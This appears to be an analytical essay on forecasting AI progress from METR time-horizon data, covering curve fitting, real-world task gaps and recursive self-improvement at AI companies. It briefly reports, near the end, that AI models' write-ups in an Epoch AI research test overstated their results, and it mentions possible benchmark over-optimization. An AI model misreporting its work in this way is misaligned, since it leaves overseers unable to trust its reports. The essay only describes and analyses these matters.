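f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

For α of at least 2, Ge and colleagues prove that f grows like e^(kx) up to time zero, keeps growing more and more slowly until the last inflection point, and then stays between 1/4 and 1. Intuitively, all k parts grow exponentially early on, and their growth rates add up. Each inflection point removes about one part from the sum, so with three parts the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to nearly zero.

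This means that the product grows fastest at the start, whereas time horizons have grown faster since 2024. The theorem treats every technology as growing exponentially from the beginning, even before anyone had invented it. The formula fitted to the data avoids this because its "1 +" lets reasoning contribute nothing at first and speed up growth later. So the theorem shows that a fixed set of technologies, each with a ceiling, must eventually level off, but it doesn't describe how AI has grown so far.

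The two-part model forecast somewhat better than the simple S-curve, but still not well. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattened. Extending the seven-month doubling from GPT-5 to that date gives a time horizon of roughly seven hours, which Opus 4.6 had passed five months before.

Its account of past progress has held up better. OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from reasoning and other later stages of training, much as Ge and colleagues supposed. Base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved hugely by GPT-6.2. OpenAI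 admits that it had little unseen text to test on, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact. If the graph is right, base ability leveled off only temporarily.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, that their models had more parameters than METR's, and that they had no independent evidence that abilities multiply or that two parts are enough. They called continued exponential growth plausible and presented their own view as an alternative that deserved equal consideration. The later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a bolder title. It repeats the claim that the inflection point has already passed and also calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

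The failed fit shows how easily a few data points can produce a precise but wrong date for a slowdown. Growth may still level off, and the paper's best point still holds. If each technology levels off, extending the exponential means predicting that new technologies will keep arriving in time. They have so far, but we can't tell from a curve fitted to their combined effect whether the next one will.

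### How long should a trend last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) used the June 2025 inflection point as his main example of a common mistake. Everyone agrees that exponential growth ends, but people wrongly infer from this that it will level off about now. Alexander's other examples are official forecasts of birth rates and solar power that repeatedly predicted a change in trend that didn't happen.

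Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, so someone who knows the size of the population can estimate when that will happen. The airspeed record passed through several generations of engine, and an engineer could have worked out that the last would top out around 3,500 km/h. Nobody understands AI progress that well. For a process we know nothing about, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend should be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

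The rule follows from an assumption about when we happen to be looking. Suppose that our moment is a random point in the trend's life, equally likely to be near the start, the middle or the end. If the trend is a years old, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is then

P = a / (a + t)

When t equals a, this probability is one half, so a is the median remaining life. Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so the default estimate is that it will last another seven. The chance of it ending within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. These probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, and Alexander admits to not knowing what it means to assume one for AI.

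The starting date is the weakest part of the calculation. Alexander's rule estimates how long a trend will last before it "changes shape" from the time since its last change. The trend changed shape around 2024, when the doubling time roughly halved, so the current trend was about 2.3 years old in May 2026. The rule therefore gives a median of 2.3 more years instead of seven.

The choice of start date makes little difference to whether the trend is likely to reach the work-month threshold of 167 hours. At the fast pace, going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 12 months, and a trend 2.3 years old has a 70% chance of lasting that long. At the slow pace it takes 24 months, and a trend that began in early 2019 has a 78% chance. Someone who accepts the rule should therefore think the horizon will probably reach the threshold.

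There are two reasons to doubt the rule, though. First, we don't look at trends at random moments. On an ordinary axis, an S-curve gains the most per year at its inflection point. People may start writing about it just then, in which case less of the growth remains than the rule implies. Second, the rule's long tail is hard to believe. Under the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 25% chance of lasting another 21 years, which is 36 doublings at seven months each. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would grow to over 500 million years of full-time work. Nobody could build or time a task like that, so anyone using the rule has to cut off the tail with outside knowledge, which means no longer treating AI as a mystery.

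The rule has also had little testing. When METR published its chart in March 2025, the trend was six years old, and the rule implied a 78% chance that it would last until November 2026. Growth did continue, but a single outcome that was already likely is weak evidence for the rule, and the pace had also changed by then.

Alexander's argument works best as a reply to people who offer "all exponentials become S-curves" as if it were a forecast. He asks them for either a model of what will stop the growth or a reason to reject the default. That seems fair, but a forecaster who publishes a date for AGI should give the same explanation, since the date depends on growth not stopping earlier.

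The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* did offer a mechanism. It predicted a return to seven-month doublings once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The result would be a burst between two stretches of ordinary growth, rather than an exponential or a plateau. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of seven-month doublings would. The post predicted that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 the doubling time was about four months, and the chart had not clearly shown a slowdown.

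### Growth faster than exponential

Other forecasters think exponential curves underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful test of this, because it judged curves on data they had not been fitted to. It used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

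Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. On the time horizon, this means a faster exponential replaced a slower one. Several curves that keep accelerating fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. There was also only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

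The study can distinguish steady growth from accelerating growth, but it can't distinguish either from the early part of an S-curve, because none of its eight curves levels off.

A second speed-up may have begun in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express quotes an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change of slope, but that reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are added. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A year of faster growth could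 also be either a steeper straight line or the start of a curve that keeps bending upward.

The strongest version of the claim is that growth follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Kwa and colleagues found that a hyperbola fitted the data up to early 2025 poorly. With data up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* found the exponential and the hyperbola nearly tied. The exponential had an Akaike weight of 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45. These weights add up to one and are higher for curves that fit closely with few parameters.

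The post then measured the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers, instead of the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, and the hyperbola got a weight of 0.99. The post warns that the weights are sensitive to which models it includes, and it had dropped GPT-2 and GPT-3 as outliers.

There is a straightforward reason why this measure can reach infinity. METR's logistic curve has a horizon h and a slope β, and the same kind of curve describes the human testers. If A stands for the AI and H for the humans, the two curves cross at a task length t given by

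ln t = (β_A ln h_A − β_H ln h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

AI success rates have fallen more steeply with task length than human ones, so β_A has been larger than β_H. As models improve, the gap between the slopes shrinks towards zero and t rises sharply. If the slopes match and the AI is already better on short tasks, it is better at every length. Steady progress in β can therefore produce an infinite horizon even though nothing about the AI itself becomes infinite.

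The infinity also means less than it might seem to. The testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks, and their fitted success rate was only 22% on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long ones, so an AI could beat them on the longest tasks and still nearly always fail. The post projected that AI would beat the testers at every length by September 2026, or by April 2027 if better-motivated people could complete 80% of 16-hour tasks. An addendum reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had already effectively matched the testers' slope, when its 50% horizon was under five hours. A measure based on slopes is also vulnerable to errors like the one METR corrected in March 2026.

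### The shape depends on the unit

Whether growth is exponential depends on what the vertical axis measures. If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 3.5 ECI points, as the recent trends suggest, then

h = h₀ × 2^((C − C₀)/3.5)

where C is the ECI score and h₀ is the horizon at a starting score C₀. Let C rise by 14 points a year, and start with a one-hour horizon at a score of 140. The last column of this example adds the model's score on a single benchmark with a difficulty of 154 and a slope of 0.1.

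| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 hour | 20% |
| 1 | 154 | 16 hours | 50% |
| 2 | 168 | 256 hours | 80% |
| 3 | 182 | 4,096 hours | 94% |

Results for the same models can form a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve, depending on the measure. Without making any arithmetic mistakes, one person can use the ECI column to show that AI is making steady progress, another can use the hours to cause alarm, and a third can use the benchmark to argue that AI is hitting a wall.

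Some evidence suggests that the conversion between scores and hours works. In April 2026, before METR had tested Claude Mythos, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared the capability scores of 14 reasoning models with their time horizons, found a very close relationship (R² = 0.977), and predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos. METR's later estimate was about the same. The match is encouraging but does not confirm the prediction precisely, because METR's interval is 2.7 doublings wide and many other predictions would also have fallen inside it.

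The conversion probably isn't constant, though. On the difficulty scale Nguyen and Fithian estimated, the growth from 3 minutes to 30 would shrink to almost nothing, and the later growth would look like a sharper acceleration. So even the claim that the trend bent upward in 2024 depends partly on the scale.

Changing the unit doesn't change the date when a model passes a given threshold, as long as the forecaster converts the threshold too. It also can't turn a plateau into continued growth, but it can remove an inflection point. An S-curve measured in hours has an inflection point at half its ceiling, while the logarithm of that curve bends downward from the start and has none. The inflection date of 6 June 2025 therefore depended on measuring ability in hours. The ceiling of three and a half hours would have been a limit on any scale, and the models released in 2026 passed it.

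## Do gains on test tasks carry over to real work?

Models have kept improving at METR's tasks, all of which a program can score. But programmers spend much of their day finding out what a colleague meant or deciding whether a feature is worth building, and no program can score that work. Critics therefore object that a chart built from scorable tasks is a poor guide to how well AI would do the rest of the job.

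Companies also train their models on tasks of this kind. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Test scores could therefore climb quickly while the rest of a job hardly changed.

For a long time this was hard to check, because AI companies didn't publish how often their models succeeded at the tasks their own staff gave them. OpenAI began publishing these figures in September 2026, and Google DeepMind later published figures for a single period.

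### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared AI's performance on internal research tasks with its benchmark results. AI succeeded 80% of the time on internal tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment. The benchmarks suggest task lengths of roughly 6 and 9 hours respectively, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

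Naam estimated those longer horizons from ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The extrapolation is short, though. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, and 9 hours is little more than double that.

The adjustment allows for failures that the model didn't cause, such as when researchers give an agent (a model that works through a task in steps, using tools) an ambiguous or impossible request, or when the agent's tools break. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent that completes 72% of all requests has completed 80% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon is the task length at which its raw success rate is 72%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure by making this kind of correction, and says the uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions much.

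### Checking the figure against OpenAI's posts

The September post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covers January to July. The November post, also titled *Research acceleration*, extends to October and gives success rates for tasks that agents did on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

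METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, so two success rates are enough to determine it. Treating the shorter group of tasks as 2.8 hours long and the longer group as 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints) gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

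The last figure for October matches Naam's but is unadjusted. Adjusting for one impossible request in ten would double it to about 32 minutes. Naam's figure therefore seems to be the right order of magnitude, and a twofold error would remove only one of the five doublings in the gap.

The 80% doubling time is much less reliable because it depends on extending a curve from success rates on tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed only 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper. The estimated 80% horizon would then have more than doubled, to 36 minutes, and the doubling time would have fallen to under five months, even though the agents had done worse. Success rates on short tasks would give a much better estimate.

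The success rates themselves also have problems. For the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and sorted tasks by the estimated time they would take a person. It understandably left out cases with an uncertain outcome, but this means the real-world data is also missing some of the work that is hardest to verify. In the six months before the post, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also announced in the post that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so the claim is compatible with a low success rate for agents working alone.

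OpenAI also warns, as iXBT reports, that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Success varies a lot with the type of task:

| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

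Between January and August, use of agents grew especially fast for technical help and monitoring, which are at the top of the table. Some of the rise from 23% to 46% could therefore come from easier requests, but probably not all of it. If the only tasks were monitoring and writing serving code, and agents had not improved at either, monitoring would have had to grow from nothing to about 40% of the total to produce the whole rise.

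The table also complicates the objection about automatic scoring. A program can run serving code and time it, yet agents do worst at that kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, against 43% for building research infrastructure, though a program would have trouble scoring an explanation. The communication tasks may simply be shorter. But how well agents do in a real workplace clearly depends on more than whether a program can check the result.

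### How much a gap delays a forecast

A constant 33-fold gap delays a forecast by about five doublings, since two to the fifth power is 32. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. At that rate, a 33-fold gap means a delay of 18 months, and Google's 41-fold gap means 19. Naam's rule of five ECI points per doubling, combined with Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months and a delay of 22 months for a 33-fold gap. A delay of this length would matter a good deal to someone expecting AGI in 2027, and much less to someone expecting it in the 2030s. Naam accepts this arithmetic, and notes that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings.

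METR expected some gap because its testers lacked background knowledge. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own researchers, missing context could account for a factor of ten, leaving a gap of a factor of 3.3, or six months. Even so, an employer who wants to replace the person who knows the project would have to wait just as long.

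A widening gap is a bigger problem. Naam says the gap widened at OpenAI from June to October, when the 80% horizon grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. The March and October figures also suggest that the gap widened. A benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.8-fold in seven months. The 80% horizon calculated from OpenAI's success rates grew only 1.3-fold, so the gap almost tripled. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so its gap widened by about half.

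The same four percentages give very different forecasts depending on which of those two results is used. The 50% horizon on real work would reach the work-month of 167 hours in about two and a half years if it doubled every five months, while the 80% horizon would take about 15 years at 19 months per doubling.

The data suggest a widening gap, but they cover only a few months at one company. Google's figures cover a single period, so they can't show a trend. OpenAI also changed its method between the two posts, according to Naam, so a chart that joined the September figures to the November ones would mix two measures.

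The gap looks less dramatic when measured as a lag in time. The 51-minute horizon on real work in March 2026 is close to what METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. The October horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is close to METR's first figure for GPT-5, from August 2025, a lag of 14 months. On METR's revised tasks, the nearest match is o3, from April 2025, a lag of 18 months. By this measure, horizons on real work trail the benchmarks by one to one and a half years, and the lag has grown somewhat. The lag is longer at 80% success, where the horizon on real work is 16 minutes, well short of the 25 minutes METR first gave GPT-5.

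People also fail at ambiguous work, and nobody has published a human success rate on the same requests. A researcher who gets a vague instruction from a colleague may well build the wrong thing. Even with clear instructions, METR's testers mostly failed at its 16-hour tasks. Without a human comparison, it's hard to say how far below a competent colleague an agent with a 46% success rate is. But a colleague can ask what the instruction meant, and OpenAI's figure for unaided work doesn't count a task as a success if a person helped the agent finish it.

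### Tasks that need judgment

METR has started to test some of the work that its original chart left out. For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one of them, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

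Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Faisal, describing the same update, says no model clears the bar on judgment-heavy work. Either way, the models seem to have improved a lot in a year without producing anything METR wanted to use.

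These results can't support a curve, because nobody knows how many doublings separate "clearly below" from "borderline above", or whether the next step up is larger. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. If he is right, it will stay hard to check whether judgment improves as fast as coding, as some forecasters assume, or more slowly, as some critics assume.

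METR's earlier *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar split inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting existing software or finding security flaws, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary would do.

An agent's results on the same task can depend on how its work is scored. A program typically scores code by running it against a set of tests. A person scoring it holistically judges the work as a whole, which could include whether a colleague could understand the code and whether it fits the rest of the project. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work holistically, and that agents also did worse on messier tasks. An agent can therefore pass a coding task on a benchmark and still produce work that an employer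 would send back. OpenAI's researchers have the same complaint. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

How much time a rising success rate saves depends largely on how long it takes to find those mistakes. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, the October agent completes it 46% of the time, and checking the result takes half an hour. Someone who tries the agent first, and does the task by hand if it fails, spends 2.1 hours on average, a saving of 29%. At March's success rate of 23%, the saving would have been only 6%. But if checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours, so even using the October agent takes longer than doing the task by hand.

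OpenAI's staff evidently value coding agents. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best agents for three months. These trades were hypothetical, and people may answer differently if they actually have to lose colleagues.

### More activity and more progress

If AI gains carry over to real work, they should eventually show up in what an organization produces. OpenAI says that its researchers are contributing code faster and that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures of activity. Its computing power also grew over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. And as agents take over some tasks, people spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate,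 which then delay the rest of the work.

A large increase in activity can bring a much smaller increase in progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's.

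Both numbers could be roughly right, however. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If half the work goes 12 times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would go only twice as fast.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, gains on tests have carried over to results, and this is the best evidence against dismissing the charts. But the index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to verify, so METR says it may exaggerate the improvement. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

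The same formula gives a reason to expect that gains on test tasks will carry over to real work late. If AI sped up 90% of the work by a factor of 12, instead of half of it, the overall speedup would rise from a factor of 1.8 to 5.7. Most of that gain would come from AI becoming useful for work it had barely helped with, and a chart of coding tasks could look much the same.

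## What has to keep growing for the trend to continue?

AI models improve because people buy more chips, gather more data and think of better methods, not because time passes. A chart with release dates along the bottom leaves out these causes. Some critics therefore object that there is no reason to expect a trend to continue if its cause is unknown. If time horizons rose because budgets rose, they may stop rising when budgets do, and the earlier points on the chart wouldn't show that in advance.

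An unexplained pattern can still be good evidence. Sailors had watched the tide turn thousands of times and could predict it long before Newton explained it. But the rise of AI has happened only once, and Ge and colleagues think it needs further breakthroughs to continue. A forecaster who knows what has been driving the curve can at least ask how long each cause will last.

### Six inputs and their limits

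Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used for the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five a year. That pace seems to have held. *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses that training Claude Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly what Epoch AI's trend predicts. The nearest physical limits are electricity and chip production, which Epoch AI thought in 2024 would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. That is 200 times the figure for Mythos Preview, an increase that would take 3.3 to 3.8 years at the same pace.

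Money may run out sooner, because investors can't pay for chips ahead of revenue indefinitely. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 was on pace for eightfold growth. Anthropic's revenue alone had been growing about tenfold a year. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier, though growth from the previous quarter had slowed to 47%, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year. Another three years of tenfold growth would bring its annual revenue to $68 trillion, more than half of current world output.

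There are fewer public figures for data and researchers. Companies rarely publish the size of their training sets. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that models would run out of new public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning eases this limit because models learn from their own attempts, but it works best on tasks that a program can grade. OpenAI reports that staff time spent on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026. Some of that came from researchers changing fields, so we can't infer from it how fast the total workforce grew. New researchers also take years to train.

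Better methods reduce the computing power a given result requires. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement halved about every eight months, but nobody knows how far it can fall.

The fastest-growing input is AI's own research work. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents did less work than its researchers. By the time of OpenAI's September report, they did 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. October's figure was 62% above September's, and another year at that monthly rate would take it to about $780,000, so this growth has to slow soon. OpenAI expects the main constraints to be computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate.

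### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Even if all of these inputs keep growing, they could produce less and less progress. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic case for expecting this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). The hypothesis he criticizes is that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

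Thorstad first argues that accelerating growth that lasts that long is an extraordinary claim, so it requires extraordinary evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations. This seems right for a curve that runs to infinity. The argument is much weaker against a forecast that horizons will reach a work-month. In May 2026, that required only 3.4 more doublings, after more than a dozen since 2019.

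Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and only huge increases in labor and capital kept Moore's law going.

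The reply is that Moore's law did keep going. An eighteenfold increase in research effort over 43 years is about 7% a year, and AI might add effort much faster than that. Thorstad answers that the depletion is a feature of the problem, so AI researchers would face it too. But there could also be vastly more of them. Thorstad also grants that depletion may not matter much for progress just beyond current knowledge, which is all that many AGI forecasts need.

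Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If nine tenths of an algorithm's work becomes faster and the rest doesn't, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. AI research also depends on mines, power plants and chip factories, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. But a tenfold limit would still allow a four-month doubling time to shrink to 12 days, which is not very reassuring to someone who hopes for slow progress.

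There is also some evidence that the work engineers do besides coding is less of a bottleneck than suspected. If coding takes half of engineers' time and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, faster coding can at most double their output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer. Either the other work also became faster, or each piece of code now needs less of it, or much of the new code isn't worth much. Thomas Kwa, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, leans toward a real gain of more than 2x, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

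Thorstad's fourth argument concerns physical and financial limits. The best transistors were already only about ten atoms across, circuits overheat if too much energy goes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. AI companies have partly escaped these limits by buying more chips. Doubling chip density every two years multiplies computing power by only 1.4 a year, far short of the four to five times in Epoch AI's estimate. But growth from buying more chips lasts only as long as companies can pay for them, so I find this the most convincing of Thorstad's arguments.

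The last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

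This finding depends heavily on the unit. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds. Thorstad invited opponents to supply a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially, and METR's time horizon, published over two years later, is a reasonable candidate. Even so, if ability on a scale like Elo follows the logarithm of computing power, steady gains on that scale still require computing power to keep multiplying.

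### When does self-improvement speed up?

These objections come down to a race between two effects. Thorstad discusses a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. To turn this into a simple model, let A be AI's ability, on a scale such as the time horizon. Suppose each doubling of A multiplies research effort by 2^a, because better AI does more of the research, and multiplies the difficulty of the next doubling by 2^d, because the easy ideas have gone. The relative growth rate is then

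(1/A) × dA/dt = k × A^(a − d)

where k is a constant. The deciding parameter is a − d, since each doubling takes 2^(d − a) times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the results are:

| a − d | Growth | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | slowing | 18 months | 25 years |
| 0 | exponential | 12 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 0.5 | faster than exponential | 9 months | 13 months |
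| 1 | hyperbolic | 7 months | 8 months |

The top and bottom rows differ by less than a year over three doublings and by more than two decades over ten. Diminishing returns are therefore a strong objection to an intelligence explosion but a fairly weak one to a forecast that needs only a few more doublings.

In Bostrom's own example, a = 1 and d = 0. Ability doubles every 18 months under constant outside effort, and then the system starts to contribute effort in proportion to its ability. If its contribution at first equals that of the outside researchers, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and the curve reaches infinity after 18 months. Thorstad objects that the history of hardware doesn't show ability doubling under constant effort, because effort was not constant and transistor counts don't measure intelligence.

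Moore's law gives a rough idea of how large d can be. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. Each doubling therefore took about 14% more effort than the last, which gives a d of only 0.19. If AI research became harder no faster than this, growth would accelerate once each doubling of ability added more than 14% to the research effort. But a value based on transistor counts may not apply to time horizons, and nobody has a reliable value of d for AI.

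Growth can also be exponential when a is smaller than d, if people keep adding effort from outside. If that effort grows at a rate g, ability eventually grows at a rate of g / (d − a). With d − a at 0.5, ability doubles every four months if effort doubles every eight. An exponential chart therefore has at least two possible explanations. Progress may be sustaining itself, or ever larger budgets may be making up for diminishing returns. In the second case, growth slows as in the table's top row once budgets stop rising. The chart looks the same in both cases, which is the best reason to ask what is causing the growth.

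### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about how much AI contributes to its own improvement comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff. Its main measure, Anthropic's ECI scores, showed a 1.9-fold speed-up, or about two years of progress in one.

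METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, as METR estimates, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

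METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Anthropic said it redacted so much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers speed up. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. However, METR doesn't accept payment for its work, and thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

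The result has several less dramatic explanations. Infobae reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may optimize its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores, and that some of Mythos's jump may come from its size. In that case, progress could slow again when the size of new models returns to trend.

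Imas and Garicano's explanation, that rising inputs account for much of the acceleration, overlaps with METR's, although the two seem to conflict. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in other kinds of spending, and a researcher who runs $2,400 worth of agents a day is both using AI for research and spending more on research. If each further gain requires another large increase in spending on agents, the feedback from using AI for research will weaken when the money runs short.

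Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers applies here too. Chalmers used Alan Turing's early success in designing computers as evidence that more intelligent designers build proportionately better machines, and Thorstad replied that one point on a curve can't show what happens further along. One year at one company is much better evidence, and it suggests that a is above zero, but it doesn't establish that a is larger than d. AI could have doubled the pace once, by taking over the easier half of the work, without causing a second doubling.

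### Can AI do the research alone?

For the feedback to grow much stronger, AI would probably have to take on the parts of research that people still do, such as finding new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method that matched Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper on that method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

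The human method is a high standard because Epoch AI chose it after it had succeeded. Most human researchers who spent a few days on the same problem would probably fall well short of it too. It is also only one method, so the percentages are weak evidence of how AI would do on other problems.

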